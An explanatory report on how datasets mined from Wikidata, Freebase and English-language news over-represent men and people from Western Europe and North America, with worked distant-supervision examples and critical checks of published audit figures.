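# Demographic and geographic skew in datasets mined from news and knowledge bases, and its effects on AI systems

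## How people end up in datasets built from news and knowledge bases

AI systems that read text, recognise faces or answer questions learn from examples. Labelling examples by hand is slow and expensive, so researchers often use software to assemble them from existing material. One common method is to match the people in news articles or photographs to a knowledge base, a database of machine-readable facts about people, places and things. This produces a mined dataset without anyone choosing the people in it individually.

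A person enters a dataset of this kind only if the knowledge base has an entry for them, a news outlet has mentioned them, and the software links the two. The big public knowledge bases include far more men than women, and they heavily over-represent people from Western Europe and North America. The news that researchers match to these entries is often in English and centred on the United States. The people in the data are therefore not representative of the world's population, and a model trained on the data may work less well for those who are missing, or may learn false patterns about those who are included.

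### What a record looks like

Wikidata is one of the largest open knowledge bases. The Wikimedia Foundation, which also runs Wikipedia, hosts it, and volunteers and automated programs edit it. Each entry has an identifier that begins with Q, so software can refer to the same person whatever the language or spelling. The physicist Marie Curie is Q7186. A bibliography site's page about her, literarybibliography.eu's *Marie Curie*, sets out facts in the same form that Wikidata uses, a property paired with one or more values:

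| Property | Value |
|---|---|
| Sex or gender | female |
| Country of citizenship | France; Poland; Russian Empire |
| Place of birth | Warsaw |
| Occupation | physicist; chemist; university teacher |

A fact in this form is a triple, consisting of a subject, a relation and an object, such as (Marie Curie, place of birth, Warsaw). The table contains eight triples, because each citizenship and each occupation counts separately. With enough triples, a program can list every female chemist born in Warsaw without reading any prose. Researchers measure skew in a similar way, by counting entries that share a gender or a country.

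Counting people by nationality requires judgment. Curie has three citizenships, one of them in an empire that no longer exists, and researchers measuring national shares have to decide whether to count her for France, Poland or both. People whose entries have no citizenship statement are left out of the count, which is common. *Filling in the Blanks?* (Ripoll, Reeves and colleagues, 2025), a review of research on Wikidata's gaps, describes a long tail of entries with only a few properties each.

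### Freebase and its successor

Much of the research on mined datasets relies on an older knowledge base, Freebase, which the company Metaweb opened to the public in 2007 and Google bought in 2010. In *Distant supervision for relation extraction without labeled data*, Mintz, Bills and colleagues (2009) list its sources as tables and text boxes in Wikipedia, the biographical database NNDB, the music database MusicBrainz, corporate data from the SEC (the US securities regulator), and direct edits by users. The SEC's files are a poor source on companies that don't report to it.

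Google announced in December 2014 that it would shut down Freebase and support Wikidata, which had launched two years earlier. Douglas (2014) wrote in *Announcement*, for Google's Knowledge Graph team, that Wikidata was growing fast and was "better-suited to lead an open collaborative knowledge base". Freebase stopped accepting edits on 31 March 2015, when it held about 3 billion facts on almost 50 million entities, and shut down on 2 May 2016. In the closing notice, *So long and thanks for all the data!*, Douglas (2016) promised to keep the downloadable copies available indefinitely, so researchers could keep using the data even though it was no longer updated.

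When Wikidata succeeded Freebase, its editors decided against importing Freebase's data directly. They wanted a source for each fact, which Freebase usually lacked, and they judged its overall quality too low. *From Freebase to Wikidata* (Pellissier Tanon, Vrandečić and colleagues, 2016) describes the compromise, a tool that showed volunteers one Freebase statement at a time to approve or reject. The team first had to match Freebase entries to Wikidata entries, and it matched 4.56 million Freebase entries, or 9.5% of the total.

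That figure overstates the loss of people, because Freebase had 11.3 million entries for musical recordings and 2.6 million for book numbers, which Wikidata did not want. But the matching relied mostly on shared links to Wikipedia articles, so entries for people without an article were hard to match. Matched entries averaged 13.9 facts and unmatched ones 5.7. Pellissier Tanon and colleagues took this as a sign that the most important entries had been matched. It could also mean that thinly documented people were the most likely to be left out, but the averages combine people with songs and books, so they cannot show whether this happened.

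### How a news sentence gets its label

Relation extraction is the task of identifying the relation a sentence states between two entities, such as that a person was born in a city or founded a company. A model for this task needs many sentences labelled with the correct relation. The hand-labelled collections that Mintz and colleagues compared their work with held about 17,000 examples. They instead used distant supervision, which automatically labels a sentence with a relation when a knowledge base links the two entities in the sentence by that relation. This let them match 1.8 million stored facts against Wikipedia's text.

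Take an invented sentence from a newspaper: "Marie Curie, a chemist born in Warsaw, will speak at the university on Friday."

1. A program that spots names marks "Marie Curie" as a person and "Warsaw" as a location.
2. A second program decides which knowledge-base entry each name refers to. This step is entity linking. It should pick the physicist's entry, and the Polish capital over the town of Warsaw in Indiana.
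3. The software looks for a triple that joins the two entries and finds (Marie Curie, place of birth, Warsaw).
4. The software attaches the label "place of birth" to the sentence and adds it to the training data.

The label is correct, although no human has read the sentence. After thousands of similar examples, a model learns that "born in" between a person and a place is strong evidence of a birthplace, and it can apply this to people who are not in the knowledge base.

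Now suppose that the paper also prints "Marie Curie returned to Warsaw on Sunday to open a hospital." The names match the same triple, so this sentence is also labeled "place of birth". The label is wrong because the sentence isn't about her birth, and training on it makes the model slightly more likely to infer that people were born in the places they return to.

Mintz and colleagues knew about this problem. They gave the example of a sentence about the Edict of Nantes and the Protestants of France, which their method would treat as evidence that France contains Nantes. They relied on volume to outweigh such cases, pooling the clues from every sentence that mentions a given pair. This worked tolerably on Wikipedia, where about two-thirds of the 10,000 new facts their system extracted were right.

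The method produces more false matches in news than in Wikipedia. Riedel, Yao and McCallum (2010), in *Modeling Relations and Their Mentions without Labeled Text*, applied it to the *New York Times*, with Freebase as the source of relations, and this became the standard pairing in the field. They checked 100 matched sentences for each of three relations. In the *Times*, 38% of the sentences that paired a person with their country did not state the person's nationality, compared with 20% in Wikipedia. The rates were 35% and 20% for birthplace, and 20% and 10% for one place containing another. Riedel and colleagues attribute the difference to the purpose of each kind of text. An encyclopedia article sets out facts about its subject, whereas a news report names a person and a country together because something happened there.

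In one real example, a *Times* article called the investor Roger McNamee, a founder of the firm Elevation Partners, "a managing director" at the firm. Because he was also a founder, distant supervision labeled the sentence as an example of founding a company. A model trained this way then labels other directors as founders. Only 45% of the 100 "founded" facts that such a model ranked highest were correct.

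Riedel and colleagues proposed a weaker assumption, that at least one of the sentences mentioning a pair states the relation, and used a model to infer which ones do. Precision on the same test rose to 72%. But when only one sentence mentions a pair, that sentence is still assumed to state the relation, even if it does not. The method therefore seems to help least with people the newspaper rarely mentions, although Riedel and colleagues did not test this for any demographic group.

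The method also misses labels it should assign. If Curie's entry had no birthplace, the first invented sentence would get no label, even though it states the fact plainly. Cai and O'Connor (2024), in *The State of Relation Extraction Data Quality*, point out that researchers have put much more effort into removing wrong labels than into finding missing ones. For DocRED, a widely used dataset of Wikipedia documents, they cite two separate checks that found around two-thirds of the true relations had no label.

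When a knowledge base lacks a fact, a sentence stating that fact can become a misleading training example rather than just an unused one. A model also needs examples of "no relation", and Riedel and colleagues drew theirs from pairs of names that share a sentence but have no link in Freebase. A true statement of someone's birthplace can therefore be labeled "no relation" if Freebase doesn't record it, and the model then learns to treat "born in" as weaker evidence than it is. If women or people from poorer countries have less complete entries, more of the sentences about them will be mislabeled this way.

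The *Times*–Freebase matching also discarded nearly all the facts it started with, because the newspaper rarely named both entities in the same sentence. Riedel and colleagues began with 3.2 million Freebase relation instances and kept about 4,700 for training, from 2005 and 2006, and 1,950 for testing, from 2007. Cai and O'Connor counted 778 citations of the dataset since 2019 and found recent papers still using the original labels, even though one re-examination had found problems in 40 of 100 sampled sentences.

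### Two kinds of skew

Under-representation means that a group makes up less of a dataset than of some reference population, the group with which one compares the dataset. The representation ratio puts a number on it:

representation ratio = (group's share of the dataset) ÷ (group's share of the reference population)

A ratio of 1 means proportional representation, and anything below 1 means under-representation. A region that has 10% of the world's people and supplies 2% of a dataset has a ratio of 0.2.

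The result depends heavily on the reference population. Suppose 20% of the engineers in a dataset are women. Women are about half of the world's population, so the ratio of their share of the dataset to their share of the world's population is 20 ÷ 50 = 0.4. If women make up 25% of the profession, the ratio relative to the profession is 20 ÷ 25 = 0.8.

Both figures are correct. Women's share of the profession is half their share of the population (25 ÷ 50 = 0.5), and 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. The 0.8 reflects who got an entry, who got into the news and whom the software matched, while the 0.5 reflects who became an engineer. Which figure matters depends on the question, so a headline percentage needs a reference population to be useful. The 0.8 is the relevant figure for judging whether Wikidata's editors overlook female engineers. The 0.4 matters more to someone who plans to train a face recognition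 system on the engineers' photographs and then use it on the general public.

Skewed association is a different fault, in which a group appears disproportionately with certain relations or roles. It can exist even where the ratio is exactly 1. In a dataset of 1,000 labelled sentences about women and 1,000 about men, for example, 300 of the women's sentences might carry the label "spouse" and only 100 of the men's. Women make up half of this dataset, about the same as their share of the world's population, but a model could still learn that a sentence about a woman is three times as likely to concern marriage as a sentence about a man. Adding another thousand sentences about women with the same mix of labels would leave that association as strong as before, so a correction that only changes headcounts can leave the skew in place.

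Terminology varies. Some papers call under-representation "allocative bias" and skewed association "representational bias", which are easy to confuse. Ripoll and colleagues note that studies of Wikidata typically treat gender as male or female, although the database allows many more values, so there is little evidence on how Wikidata covers people of other genders.

### Where skew can enter

- The record: someone has to create a person's entry and fill it in. Ripoll and colleagues report that few Wikidata editors work across the whole database; most keep to a limited number of topics that interest them.
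- The news: journalists and editors decide who is worth a story, and researchers decide which newspapers to use. A mayor in New Jersey has a far better chance of appearing in the *New York Times* than a mayor in Bihar.
- The extraction: software can miss a name or link it to the wrong entry. Riedel and colleagues linked names by matching them with the main name in Freebase, so an article that called Curie "Maria Skłodowska-Curie" would have failed to match an entry headed "Marie Curie". Researchers also choose which relations to keep.
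- The trained model: a model can reproduce the skew in its data, weaken it or make it worse. Ripoll and colleagues warn that gaps in a knowledge base may pass into the systems that people build on it, but how much gets through differs from one kind of system to another and takes an experiment to find out.

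## Who is recorded in Freebase and Wikidata

Kronk's *Initial Evaluation of Potential Bias in Coverage of Humans in Wikidata* (2026) is the fullest count of the people in Wikidata. Kronk downloaded 6,505,428 entries for humans on 6 August 2026. Among those with a stated gender, 28.71% were women. About 53% of the citizenship statements named a country in Western Europe or North America, which by the paper's figures have 14% of the world's population. These results broadly agree with earlier research, but some of the paper's figures contradict each other, and Wikidata has entries for many more people than the 6.5 million counted.

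### The audit of August 2026

Women's share depends heavily on occupation. In Kronk's data, women are 11.2% of physicists, 10.1% of mathematicians and 14.8% of computer scientists. They are 0.6% of baseball players and, to two decimal places, 0% of Catholic priests. Opera singers, dancers and psychotherapists are all within one percentage point of parity, while 81.4% of nurses and 98.4% of beauty pageant contestants are women. Kronk compares every occupation with a 50% benchmark, so differences from it reflect both who enters an occupation and whom Wikidata records from it. For example, the Catholic Church ordains only men, so more complete coverage of priests in Wikidata would not raise women's share.

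The United States has the most citizenship statements, 9.5% of the total. Germany and Japan have about 6.5% each, France has 5.8%, Indonesia 4.1% and Norway 3.4%. Norway has about 5.6 million people, or 0.07% of the world's population, so its representation ratio is nearly 50. Indonesia's ratio is slightly above 1.

The distribution of languages is even more uneven. English accounts for 29.8% of the statements about which languages a person speaks or writes and German for 26.5%, compared with 0.33% for Bengali, 0.17% for Hindi and 0.06% for Swahili. Every person in the dataset has a name in English, but only 18.2% have one in Hindi and 5.1% in Swahili, so software that tries to match people named in a Hindi newspaper to their Wikidata entries has far fewer names to work with.

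Several of Kronk's ratios do not follow from the shares. Dividing 53% by 14% gives 3.8, but Kronk reports 5.50, which would require a share of 77%. The other 86% of the world's population would then have 23% of the statements, a ratio of 0.27, which is the figure Kronk reports for the Global South (a term the paper does not define). The ratios therefore seem to come from a different tally than the 53%. If the 53% is right, the ratio for everyone outside the two regions is 47 ÷ 86, or 0.55. The label "Western Europe" is also doubtful, because 14% is roughly the population share of North America and all of Europe, and Kronk's regional chart uses the UN definition of Europe, which includes the east.

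The paper also gives a ratio of 0.11 for women from outside the two regions, lower than for either group alone. That figure probably has the same problem. If 47% of statements are about people from outside the two regions, and even a fifth of those people are women, the ratio is about 0.22.

Of the 1,843,024 people whose birthplaces Kronk could classify as urban or rural, 2.48% had rural birthplaces, while 27.4% of the world's population is rural. These percentages give a ratio of 0.09, but the paper reports 0.07. The paper's figure may include in its denominator another 508,270 people whose birthplaces Kronk could not place on the map, since adding them gives 0.07.

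Kronk suggests that adding coordinates to the entries for small towns and villages would help, which implies that many of the unplaced birthplaces are small. If all 508,270 unplaced births were rural, the rural share would be 23.6% instead of 2.5%. The true share must be somewhere between these figures, but it can't be determined from the data. Kronk also used a single modern map of urban areas, so a village that has since become part of a city counts as urban.

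Kronk reports 5,178,210 citizenship statements for 2,489,203 people, or 2.1 each. Some people have several, like Marie Curie, who has three, but an average above two seems too high. Perhaps the query returned a separate row for each of a person's occupations and so counted the same citizenship repeatedly, which would give extra weight to people with detailed entries.

### How much is missing

Most entries lack most of the facts that an audit needs:

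| Statement | Share of Kronk's entries that have it |
|---|---|
| Sex or gender | 80.28% |
| Citizenship | 38.26% |
| Place of birth | 36.14% |
| Ethnic group | 1.20% |
| Sexual orientation | 0.23% |

How much this matters depends on why the facts are missing. If editors omit citizenship mainly from short entries, a researcher can partly correct for it, because the length of an entry is visible. Statisticians call data "missing at random" when other recorded facts can predict the gaps. Gaps are harder to correct for when they depend on the missing value itself, which is called "missing not at random". Kronk's tests suggest that gender, citizenship, birthplace, language and occupation are closer to missing at random, and ethnicity and sexual orientation closer to missing not at random, although no test on the recorded data alone can prove this.

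Of the 15,240 people in Wikidata with a stated sexual orientation, 75.5% are not heterosexual. Editors rarely record that someone is straight, so the figure is almost useless for judging how well Wikidata covers gay people.

Ethnicity data has the same weakness, which undermines the best-known figures on race. Shaik, Ilievski and Morstatter (2021), in *Analyzing Race and Country of Citizenship Bias in Wikidata*, sorted the 50 most common ethnic groups in Wikidata into races by hand. They found that 37.6% of people were white, compared with 17.8% of the world's population, and that the white share rose to 70.7% among engineers and 84.0% among scientists. These figures cover only people with a stated ethnicity, and the largest group among such people in Kronk's data is African Americans, at 22.4%. The review by Ripoll and colleagues wrongly repeats the 37% as a share of all human entries.

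The population figures used for comparison are also unreliable. Shaik and colleagues list Middle Eastern people as 24.6% of the world's population in their table on race, but list the Middle East as 5.6% in their table on citizenship. They also conclude that Wikidata under-represents every race except white people, although their table shows Black and Asian people above their share of the world's population. The excess of white scientists is large enough that it may well be real, but these data are too selective to measure it.

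### Is 6.5 million everyone?

Kronk's dataset covers only some of the people in Wikidata. A query in UMBC's teaching slides, *Exploring Wikidata Through Queries*, returned 10,298,074 humans in autumn 2022. That total could include a few people counted twice, but not millions.

*Quantifying the Gap* (Zhang and Terveen, 2021) used a complete copy of Wikidata from October 2019, which contained 5,477,414 humans. Of these, 2,513,518 had a citizenship, a gender, an occupation and a date of birth. Seven years later, Kronk found only 2,489,203 people with a citizenship. Editors are very unlikely to have deleted citizenships on that scale while adding millions of people, which is another reason not to read Kronk's 38% as the completeness of Wikidata as a whole.

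One possible explanation is that the query accepted only entries with an English name. This would produce the 100% English coverage for names that Kronk reports. It would also exclude people whom editors have named only in other languages, who are likely to be disproportionately from countries where English is uncommon. Kronk does not discuss this, and other faults in the download could also have shrunk the dataset.

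### Has women's share risen?

The earlier counts look much lower than Kronk's 28.7%, but they counted different people.

The best figure for Freebase comes from *It's a Man's Wikipedia?* (Wagner, Garcia and colleagues, 2015). The study took a list of about 120,000 notable people from Freebase and kept only those with a recorded gender and full birth and death records, which excluded the living. Of the 109,481 with Wikipedia articles, 12,685 (11.6%) were women. *Women Through the Glass Ceiling* (Wagner, Graells-Garrido and colleagues, 2016), by some of the same researchers, counted all the biographies in English Wikipedia whose subject's gender could be established. Using data from 2014, it found that 15.5% were about women, compared with 13.2% in the German edition and 22.6% in the Korean. Wikipedia's WikiProject Women in Red, a volunteer group that writes about women, put the English figure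 at 20.32% on 14 March 2026.

| Date of data | Who is in the count | Women | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 109,481 dead people from Freebase with Wikipedia articles | 11.6% | Wagner and colleagues, 2015 |
| 2014 | 893,380 English Wikipedia biographies with known gender | 15.5% | Wagner and colleagues, 2016 |
| October 2019 | 5.5 million human entries in Wikidata | under 22% | Zhang and Terveen |
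| March 2026 | 2.1 million English Wikipedia biographies | 20.3% | Wikipedia's WikiProject Women in Red |
| August 2026 | 5.2 million Wikidata entries with a stated gender | 28.7% | Kronk |
| August 2026 | The same women, as a share of all 6.5 million entries | 23.0% | calculated from Kronk |

English Wikipedia is the only like-for-like comparison here, and women's share of its biographies rose slowly, by about five points in twelve years. It gained about 1.2 million biographies between the two counts, and about 24% of those were of women, so even the new material was far from parity.

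The change in women's share of Wikidata entries since 2019 is uncertain. Kronk calls 28% a close match to Zhang and Terveen's 22%. Women make up only 23.0% of all entries in 2026, which would mean hardly any change. But that figure counts everyone of unstated gender as not a woman, and Zhang and Terveen noted that nearly all entries had a gender in 2019. The rise could therefore be anywhere from one to seven percentage points, before allowing for the millions of people absent from Kronk's data.

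There is no usable trend for citizenship. Shaik and colleagues found that 57.1% of people had a European citizenship and 16.5% a North American one. The total, 73.6%, is 5.2 times the two continents' combined 14.25% share of world population, compared with a ratio of 3.8 from Kronk's shares. But Shaik and colleagues counted only the 50 most common countries, which is presumably why their table gives Africa 0.00%. Leaving out the other countries inflates the shares of those counted. Like Kronk, they also compared people from all of history with people alive now. Europe had a larger share of the world's population in 1900 than it has today, so this comparison accounts for some of the excess. Overall, Europe and North America appear to have around four or five times their share of world population.

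### Why the records are skewed

For most of history, women could not hold the positions that make people famous. Wagner and colleagues (2016) found that, among English Wikipedia biographies with a birth date, women were 7.8% of people born before 1900 and 16.8% of those born later. The share keeps rising with birth year, from 23% for people born in 1963 to 29% for those born in 1983, according to the University of Texas Libraries.

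Past exclusion does not explain the whole gender gap. If it did, the gap would have nearly closed for people born in 1983, but Zhang and Terveen found that among Americans born since 1950, women's share stayed between 20% and 25% for every birth year up to 1990. It then climbed to 42% for people born in 2000. Some of this improvement may disappear as more of that generation are added to Wikidata. Fewer than 300 people born in 2000 had an entry, compared with several thousand for each year of the 1980s, and the mix of occupations had changed. Four male-dominated sports supplied almost 46% of the entries for people born from 1986 to 1990, while three such sports supplied 29% for those born from 1996 to 2000, with actors and singers making up much of the difference.

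Sport contributes heavily to Wikidata's gender skew because Wikidata has so many athletes. In Zhang and Terveen's data, 99.8% of American football players are men, and American football player was among the five most common occupations in every five-year group. A knowledge base that covered men and women equally well within each occupation would still be mostly male if it recorded every professional footballer but only a few nurses.

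#### Published coverage

Under Wikidata's notability rule, editors should only add people who "can be described using serious and publicly available references". The rule formally applies the same standard to women and men, but if journalists and scholars write less about women, fewer women qualify, and the imbalance carries over into Wikidata.

Other reference works suggest that this is a large part of the explanation. Martel and Villeneuve (2026), in *Cartographier le fossé des genres dans les ressources biographiques*, examined 101 encyclopedias and biographical dictionaries and reported a figure of 11.2%, which appears to be women's share of the entries. The share in English Wikipedia is nearly twice that. *Biographical articles in scientific literature* traced scholarly journal articles about individuals from 1945 to 2014. Women's share rose until the 1970s and then stayed at around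 20% for four decades, while women were entering the professions in large numbers. An editor who relied on such sources would have reproduced the gap.

The rule also leaves room for judgment. When Donna Strickland won the Nobel Prize in Physics in 2018, she had no Wikipedia article because an editor had earlier decided that her work did not meet the criteria. Huq and Ciampaglia (2025), in *Survival of the Notable*, studied editors' debates over whether to delete articles and found that editors merged or redirected women's biographies into men's more often than the reverse. A woman whose article is merged into her husband's is still in the encyclopedia, but she is harder for software to find as a separate person.

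#### Who edits

Most Wikipedia editors are men. *Quality of Male and Female Medical Content on English-Language Wikipedia* cites studies in several languages in which 85% to 90% of editors identified as male, and Minguillón, Meneses and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring the gender gap in the Spanish Wikipedia*, could identify only 11.6% of the editors they analysed as women. Ripoll and colleagues found little research on who edits Wikidata, and say it is unclear whether the Wikipedia figures apply there. Zhang and Terveen suggest that male editors write about what interests them, which would explain the large number of footballers, but they did not test this. Footballers would also be easy for editors of any gender to add, because sports leagues publish complete lists of their players and newspapers report on nearly all of them.

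Biology provides better evidence that Wikipedia's editors affect who is recorded, because they changed their behaviour there. David Alvarez-Ponce and Niveda Iyengar listed all 5,825 tenured and tenure-track biology professors at 146 leading American research universities and searched English Wikipedia for each one. Dolan (2026), in *Female biology professors are now more likely to have a Wikipedia page*, reports that 197 of the 2,104 women had a biography (9.36%), compared with 278 of the 3,721 men (7.47%). Men were ahead until 2018, and women overtook them in 2022.

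Women are 36% of these professors and 41% of those with biographies. Their share of the biographies is 1.15 times their share of the profession and 0.83 times their share of the general population. The gap between women and men is largest among full professors, where 19.4% of women and 12.7% of men have a biography. Assistant professors of both sexes are about equally likely to have one.

The timing suggests that editors caused the change. The editing group Women in Red began in 2015, and nothing else about academic biology seems to have changed fast enough to explain a reversal by 2022. *Women in blue?* (Bayer and Czarking0, 2026) quotes the study's finding that editors affiliated with the group wrote 78 of the 163 women's biographies created since 2015.

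The women with pages had fewer publications and citations than the men. Women in the field publish less on average, and Dolan notes that they tend to have heavier teaching loads and fewer resources, so this difference alone would not show that women need fewer achievements to get a page. But Alvarez-Ponce and Iyengar also sorted the professors into 13 groups by h-index, which combines the number of a researcher's papers with how often others cite them. Women were more likely than men to have a page in the nine groups with the highest scores, and there was no difference in the lowest groups.

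These results cover a small and prominent group. The professors were all employed in 2024, so the figures for earlier years leave out anyone who retired or left before then. Earlier studies of sociologists, economists and physicists found men about twice as likely as women to have a biography. But a German study by Lina Spagert, Zeynep İnal and Elke Wolf, which Bayer and Czarking0 also describe, suggests that biology is not unique. In a survey of 1,839 professors, women in science and engineering were more likely than their male colleagues to have an article in German Wikipedia, and gender made no difference in other subjects.

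#### Bulk imports

Automated programs add much of Wikidata's content by copying other databases. An import can suddenly change how many people are recorded from each country, without anyone deciding that a country deserves more attention. It also reproduces any skew in whom the original database includes.

Kronk's data contain some likely traces of automated imports. Czech accounts for 7.4% of the language statements, about 50 times Czech speakers' share of the world's population (about 0.15%). The people recorded as Czech speakers are also 47.2% women, far above the average for the whole dataset. Editors' interest in Czech biography is unlikely to explain both figures, but an import from a national library's catalogue of authors might. Similar imports could explain the figures for Norway and Indonesia. This is a guess, because Kronk did not trace where the entries came from. Testing it would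 require going through the edit histories to separate what programs added from what people added.

If the guess is right, geographic skew depends partly on which countries have put their records online in a convenient format. That would help explain why a rich country of 5.6 million people is so well represented, and why Indonesia is the exception among poorer countries.

### Does Wikidata mirror inequality or add to it?

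Researchers disagree about whether knowledge bases reflect existing inequality or make it worse. The answer affects what a correction should target. If Wikidata only mirrors the published record, its editors can correct only part of the skew, and people who use the data will have to adjust for the rest.

People who argue that Wikipedia editors treat men and women alike usually start with a 2015 study by Wagner and colleagues. They checked what proportion of the men and women on each of three lists of notable people had articles in six language editions of Wikipedia. The proportion was as high for women as for men, and slightly higher in most editions.

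The lists were heavily male, though. One, from Charles Murray's book *Human Accomplishment*, had 88 women among 4,002 people. If a list includes only the most famous women but also moderately famous men, the women on it should be *more* likely than the men to have an article, so equal coverage would suggest bias against women. Wagner and colleagues raised this problem and hoped that three lists with little overlap would not all share the same bias, but a society that overlooks women could easily bias all three in the same direction.

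Two of the lists also depended on Wikipedia. Freebase took much of its data from Wikipedia, and the Pantheon list included only people who already had articles there in more than 25 languages. Using these lists to check Wikipedia's coverage is close to circular. Murray's list was more independent, but he relied mainly on sources in the Roman alphabet.

In a 2016 follow-up study that used no outside lists, Wagner and colleagues reasoned that if women must be more notable than men to be included, the women included will be more notable on average, and the shortage of women will be greatest among minor figures. They measured notability by the number of Wikipedia language editions with an article on the person. Among people born since 1900 who appeared in only one edition, there were 5.62 men for every woman, compared with 4.94 expected if the genders were shuffled at random. After adjusting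 for profession and decade of birth, women appeared in about 13% more editions than men over the whole dataset, but in slightly fewer among people born before 1900.

Wagner and colleagues call this a subtle glass ceiling. The effect is small, and they note that it does not show what causes the ceiling. Wikipedia's editors may demand more of women, or newspapers may have covered minor male figures and ignored comparable women. In academic biology, women are now more likely than men with the same h-index to have an article, so the ceiling is not a fixed feature of Wikipedia.

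Zhang and Terveen studied five academic professions in the United States: chemistry, computer science, economics, psychology and sociology. For each, they compared women's share of the workforce, of award winners from the main professional society, and of the people in Wikidata. Women's share was much lower in Wikidata than in the workforce, but about the same as among the award winners. Wikidata covered over 90% of the prize-winning economists but only about 40% of the prize-winning chemists. Coverage did not differ significantly between men and women in any of the five professions. Men's entries had slightly more statements on average (19.7 against 18.4), but the other measures of quality did not differ significantly.

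The paper concluded that within these professions Wikidata is no more biased than the real world. This is too generous if "the real world" means the people who do the work, because Wikidata matched the judgment of prize committees. The statistical test also compared just five pairs of percentages, so it could easily have missed a modest difference. The result applies only within professions, and the same paper found that Wikidata draws heavily on occupations that are nearly all male.

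Within a profession, the gender imbalance in the data reflects the existing record fairly closely, but that record was already selective. The choice of professions adds to the imbalance, and organised editing can reverse it in places.

Wikidata's geographic gap, unlike its gender gap, may originate in Wikidata itself. Ripoll and colleagues, who separate gaps that originate in Wikidata from those inherited from outside, cite a 2022 analysis by David Abián, Albert Meroño-Peñuela and Elena Simperl. It attributed the gender gap to society and to Wikidata's sources, but found that the gap between richer and poorer countries was larger than users' interests would predict. Ripoll and colleagues also cite Waqās Ahmed and Martin Poulter, who found that Western artists typically had four times as many statements as non-Western ones, and Western artworks nine times as many. Ripoll and colleagues treat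 this as a bias of Wikidata's own, since it reflects neither the number nor the importance of the artists. But the same gap could arise without any preference among the editors if Western museums have put more of their catalogues online, so the conclusion does not quite follow.

### What the entries associate with women

Headcounts don't measure differences in how men and women are described. In the biographies that Wagner and colleagues studied in 2015, an English article containing the word "husband" was 9.2 times as likely to be about a woman as about a man, and one that mentioned divorce was 4.4 times as likely. Depending on the language, between 23% and 32% of the 150 words most typical of women's articles concerned gender, relationships or family, compared with at most 4% for men's. In English, the words most typical of men's articles were related to baseball, football and the infantry.

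Some of this also appears in the structured data. The 2016 study used DBpedia, a knowledge base built from the fact boxes in Wikipedia articles, and found that modern women's entries were more likely than men's to name a spouse. Distant supervision needs a marriage triple to label a sentence "spouse", so this difference affects the training data as well as the encyclopedia. But Ripoll and colleagues cite a study of members of the European Parliament in which Wikidata recorded family relations about equally for both sexes. Politicians' entries are unusually standardised, so that result may not extend to actors or athletes.

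### Gaps that few people have measured

Ripoll and colleagues searched four research databases and followed citations, but found only 45 relevant studies. Gender had by far the most evidence. They relied mainly on Shaik and colleagues for evidence on race. Only one study examined whether Wikidata favours recent people over earlier ones. They found no studies on sexual orientation and none specifically about age, although researchers had identified both as likely gaps in Wikimedia's projects.

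Kronk has since counted sexual orientation and rural birthplaces, but the size of both gaps remains unknown because only 0.23% of entries record sexual orientation and half a million birthplaces are impossible to classify. Gender beyond male and female is hard to study for similar reasons. Only 0.02% of the people with a stated gender have a value other than male or female, and Wikidata lists trans women and trans men separately from women and men, which makes even that number hard to interpret.

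Some of these fields should probably stay empty. Kronk points out that recording people's gender identity or sexuality more fully could violate their privacy, and in many countries it would put them in danger. An auditor can reasonably ask for more Hindi names and village coordinates, but a better estimate for sexuality might have to come from surveying a sample of people with their consent, without adding anything to the public record. Predicting the missing values from Wikidata would carry the same privacy risk, and the predictions would rely on the skewed records.

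## Who and which countries English-language news covers

A person with a Wikidata entry enters a mined dataset only if the news also mentions them, and news coverage is itself skewed. Women make up about a quarter of the people in the world's news. In a network built from English-language news quotations, men account for about 87% of appearances and Americans for nearly half. These figures can't be applied to individual newspapers, because coverage varies widely by country, topic and a person's role in the story.

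### The Global Media Monitoring Project

Volunteers for the Global Media Monitoring Project have counted women and men in the news every five years since 1995. *Who Makes the News?* (Macharia, Dueñas Guzmán and Molina, 2025) reports the results of the latest count, held on 6 May 2025. Teams in 94 countries (an annex gives 92) chose newspapers, radio and television bulletins and news websites, following guidance on the minimum number for each country. They coded every story by hand, recording its topic and the sex, occupation and role of each person in it. The sample contained 30,049 stories and 58,563 people. The project weighted the results by population, number of outlets and audience reach, using square roots so that large countries count for more but do not dominate.

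Women were 26% of the people seen, heard or spoken about in print and broadcast news in 2025, and 29% on news websites. The print and broadcast figure was 17% in 1995 and 24% in 2010.

Women's share depends heavily on what a person is doing in the story:

| Role in the story | Women, print and broadcast | Women, news websites |
|---|---|---|
| Voice of popular opinion, such as a passer-by | 45% | 40% |
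| Speaking from personal experience | 42% | 39% |
| Eyewitness | 35% | 34% |
| Subject of the story | 24% | 29% |
| Expert or commentator | 23% | 28% |
| Spokesperson for a person or group | 23% | 25% |

Most experts and spokespeople in news stories are men, so men supply most of the interpretation readers get of what events mean and what organisations' positions are. Experts and spokespeople are also far more likely than passers-by to have a Wikidata entry. Newspaper reporters quote about the same share of the women and men in their stories (53% and 50%), so the imbalance in quotations comes mostly from whom reporters include and in what role.

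The percentages show that women are a larger share of eyewitnesses than of experts. UN Women, which supports the project, summarized this as reporters quoting women more often as eyewitnesses than as experts, but that does not follow, because eyewitnesses are rare. In the British print and broadcast sample, 48 women appeared as experts and 42 as eyewitnesses. In Australia, the numbers were 59 and 0.

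Foreign news includes fewer women than domestic news. They were 30% of people in local stories, 27% in national ones and 20% in international ones, where their share has fallen from 26% in 2010. A dataset built from a newspaper's foreign pages will therefore probably include fewer women from other countries than one built from those countries' local news. Women's share also varied by topic, from 36% in science and health stories to 22% in politics and 15% in sport.

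### What one day's news can show

A single day is enough for a rough worldwide average, because unusual stories in different countries partly cancel out. The long-term trend is also fairly trustworthy, because the core method has stayed the same since 1995. But a story that dominates everywhere does not cancel out. The conclave to elect a new pope was due to begin the day after the monitoring, and it was the biggest story in many countries. The project counts religion as social and legal news, where women's share fell from 32% in 2020 to 27%. The conclave may explain much of that fall, because the cardinals are all men.

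The figures for single countries are much less reliable. North America has the highest reported share of women among people in print and broadcast news, at 40%, but that figure seems to be based on only 269 people in American news. Canada's row in the country tables is blank, and the North American percentages for each topic match those for the United States. A random sample of 269 people would have a margin of error of about six points either way. The real margin is wider because people in the same story are not independent of each other.

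The American sample also has an unusual mix of topics. Of its 107 women, 49 appeared in sport or in celebrity, arts and media stories, where women were nearly half of the people, compared with 15% worldwide. In all other topics, women were 58 of 188 people, or 31%. In American newspapers alone, women were 46% of 190 people, which is not a reliable estimate of the normal level for the American press.

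Other countries with a large English-language press have bigger samples and lower shares of women. Women made up 36% of the 1,425 people in the British sample, 33% of 1,907 in the Australian sample and 17% of 1,011 in the Indian sample, although the tables do not separate India's English-language outlets from those in other languages.

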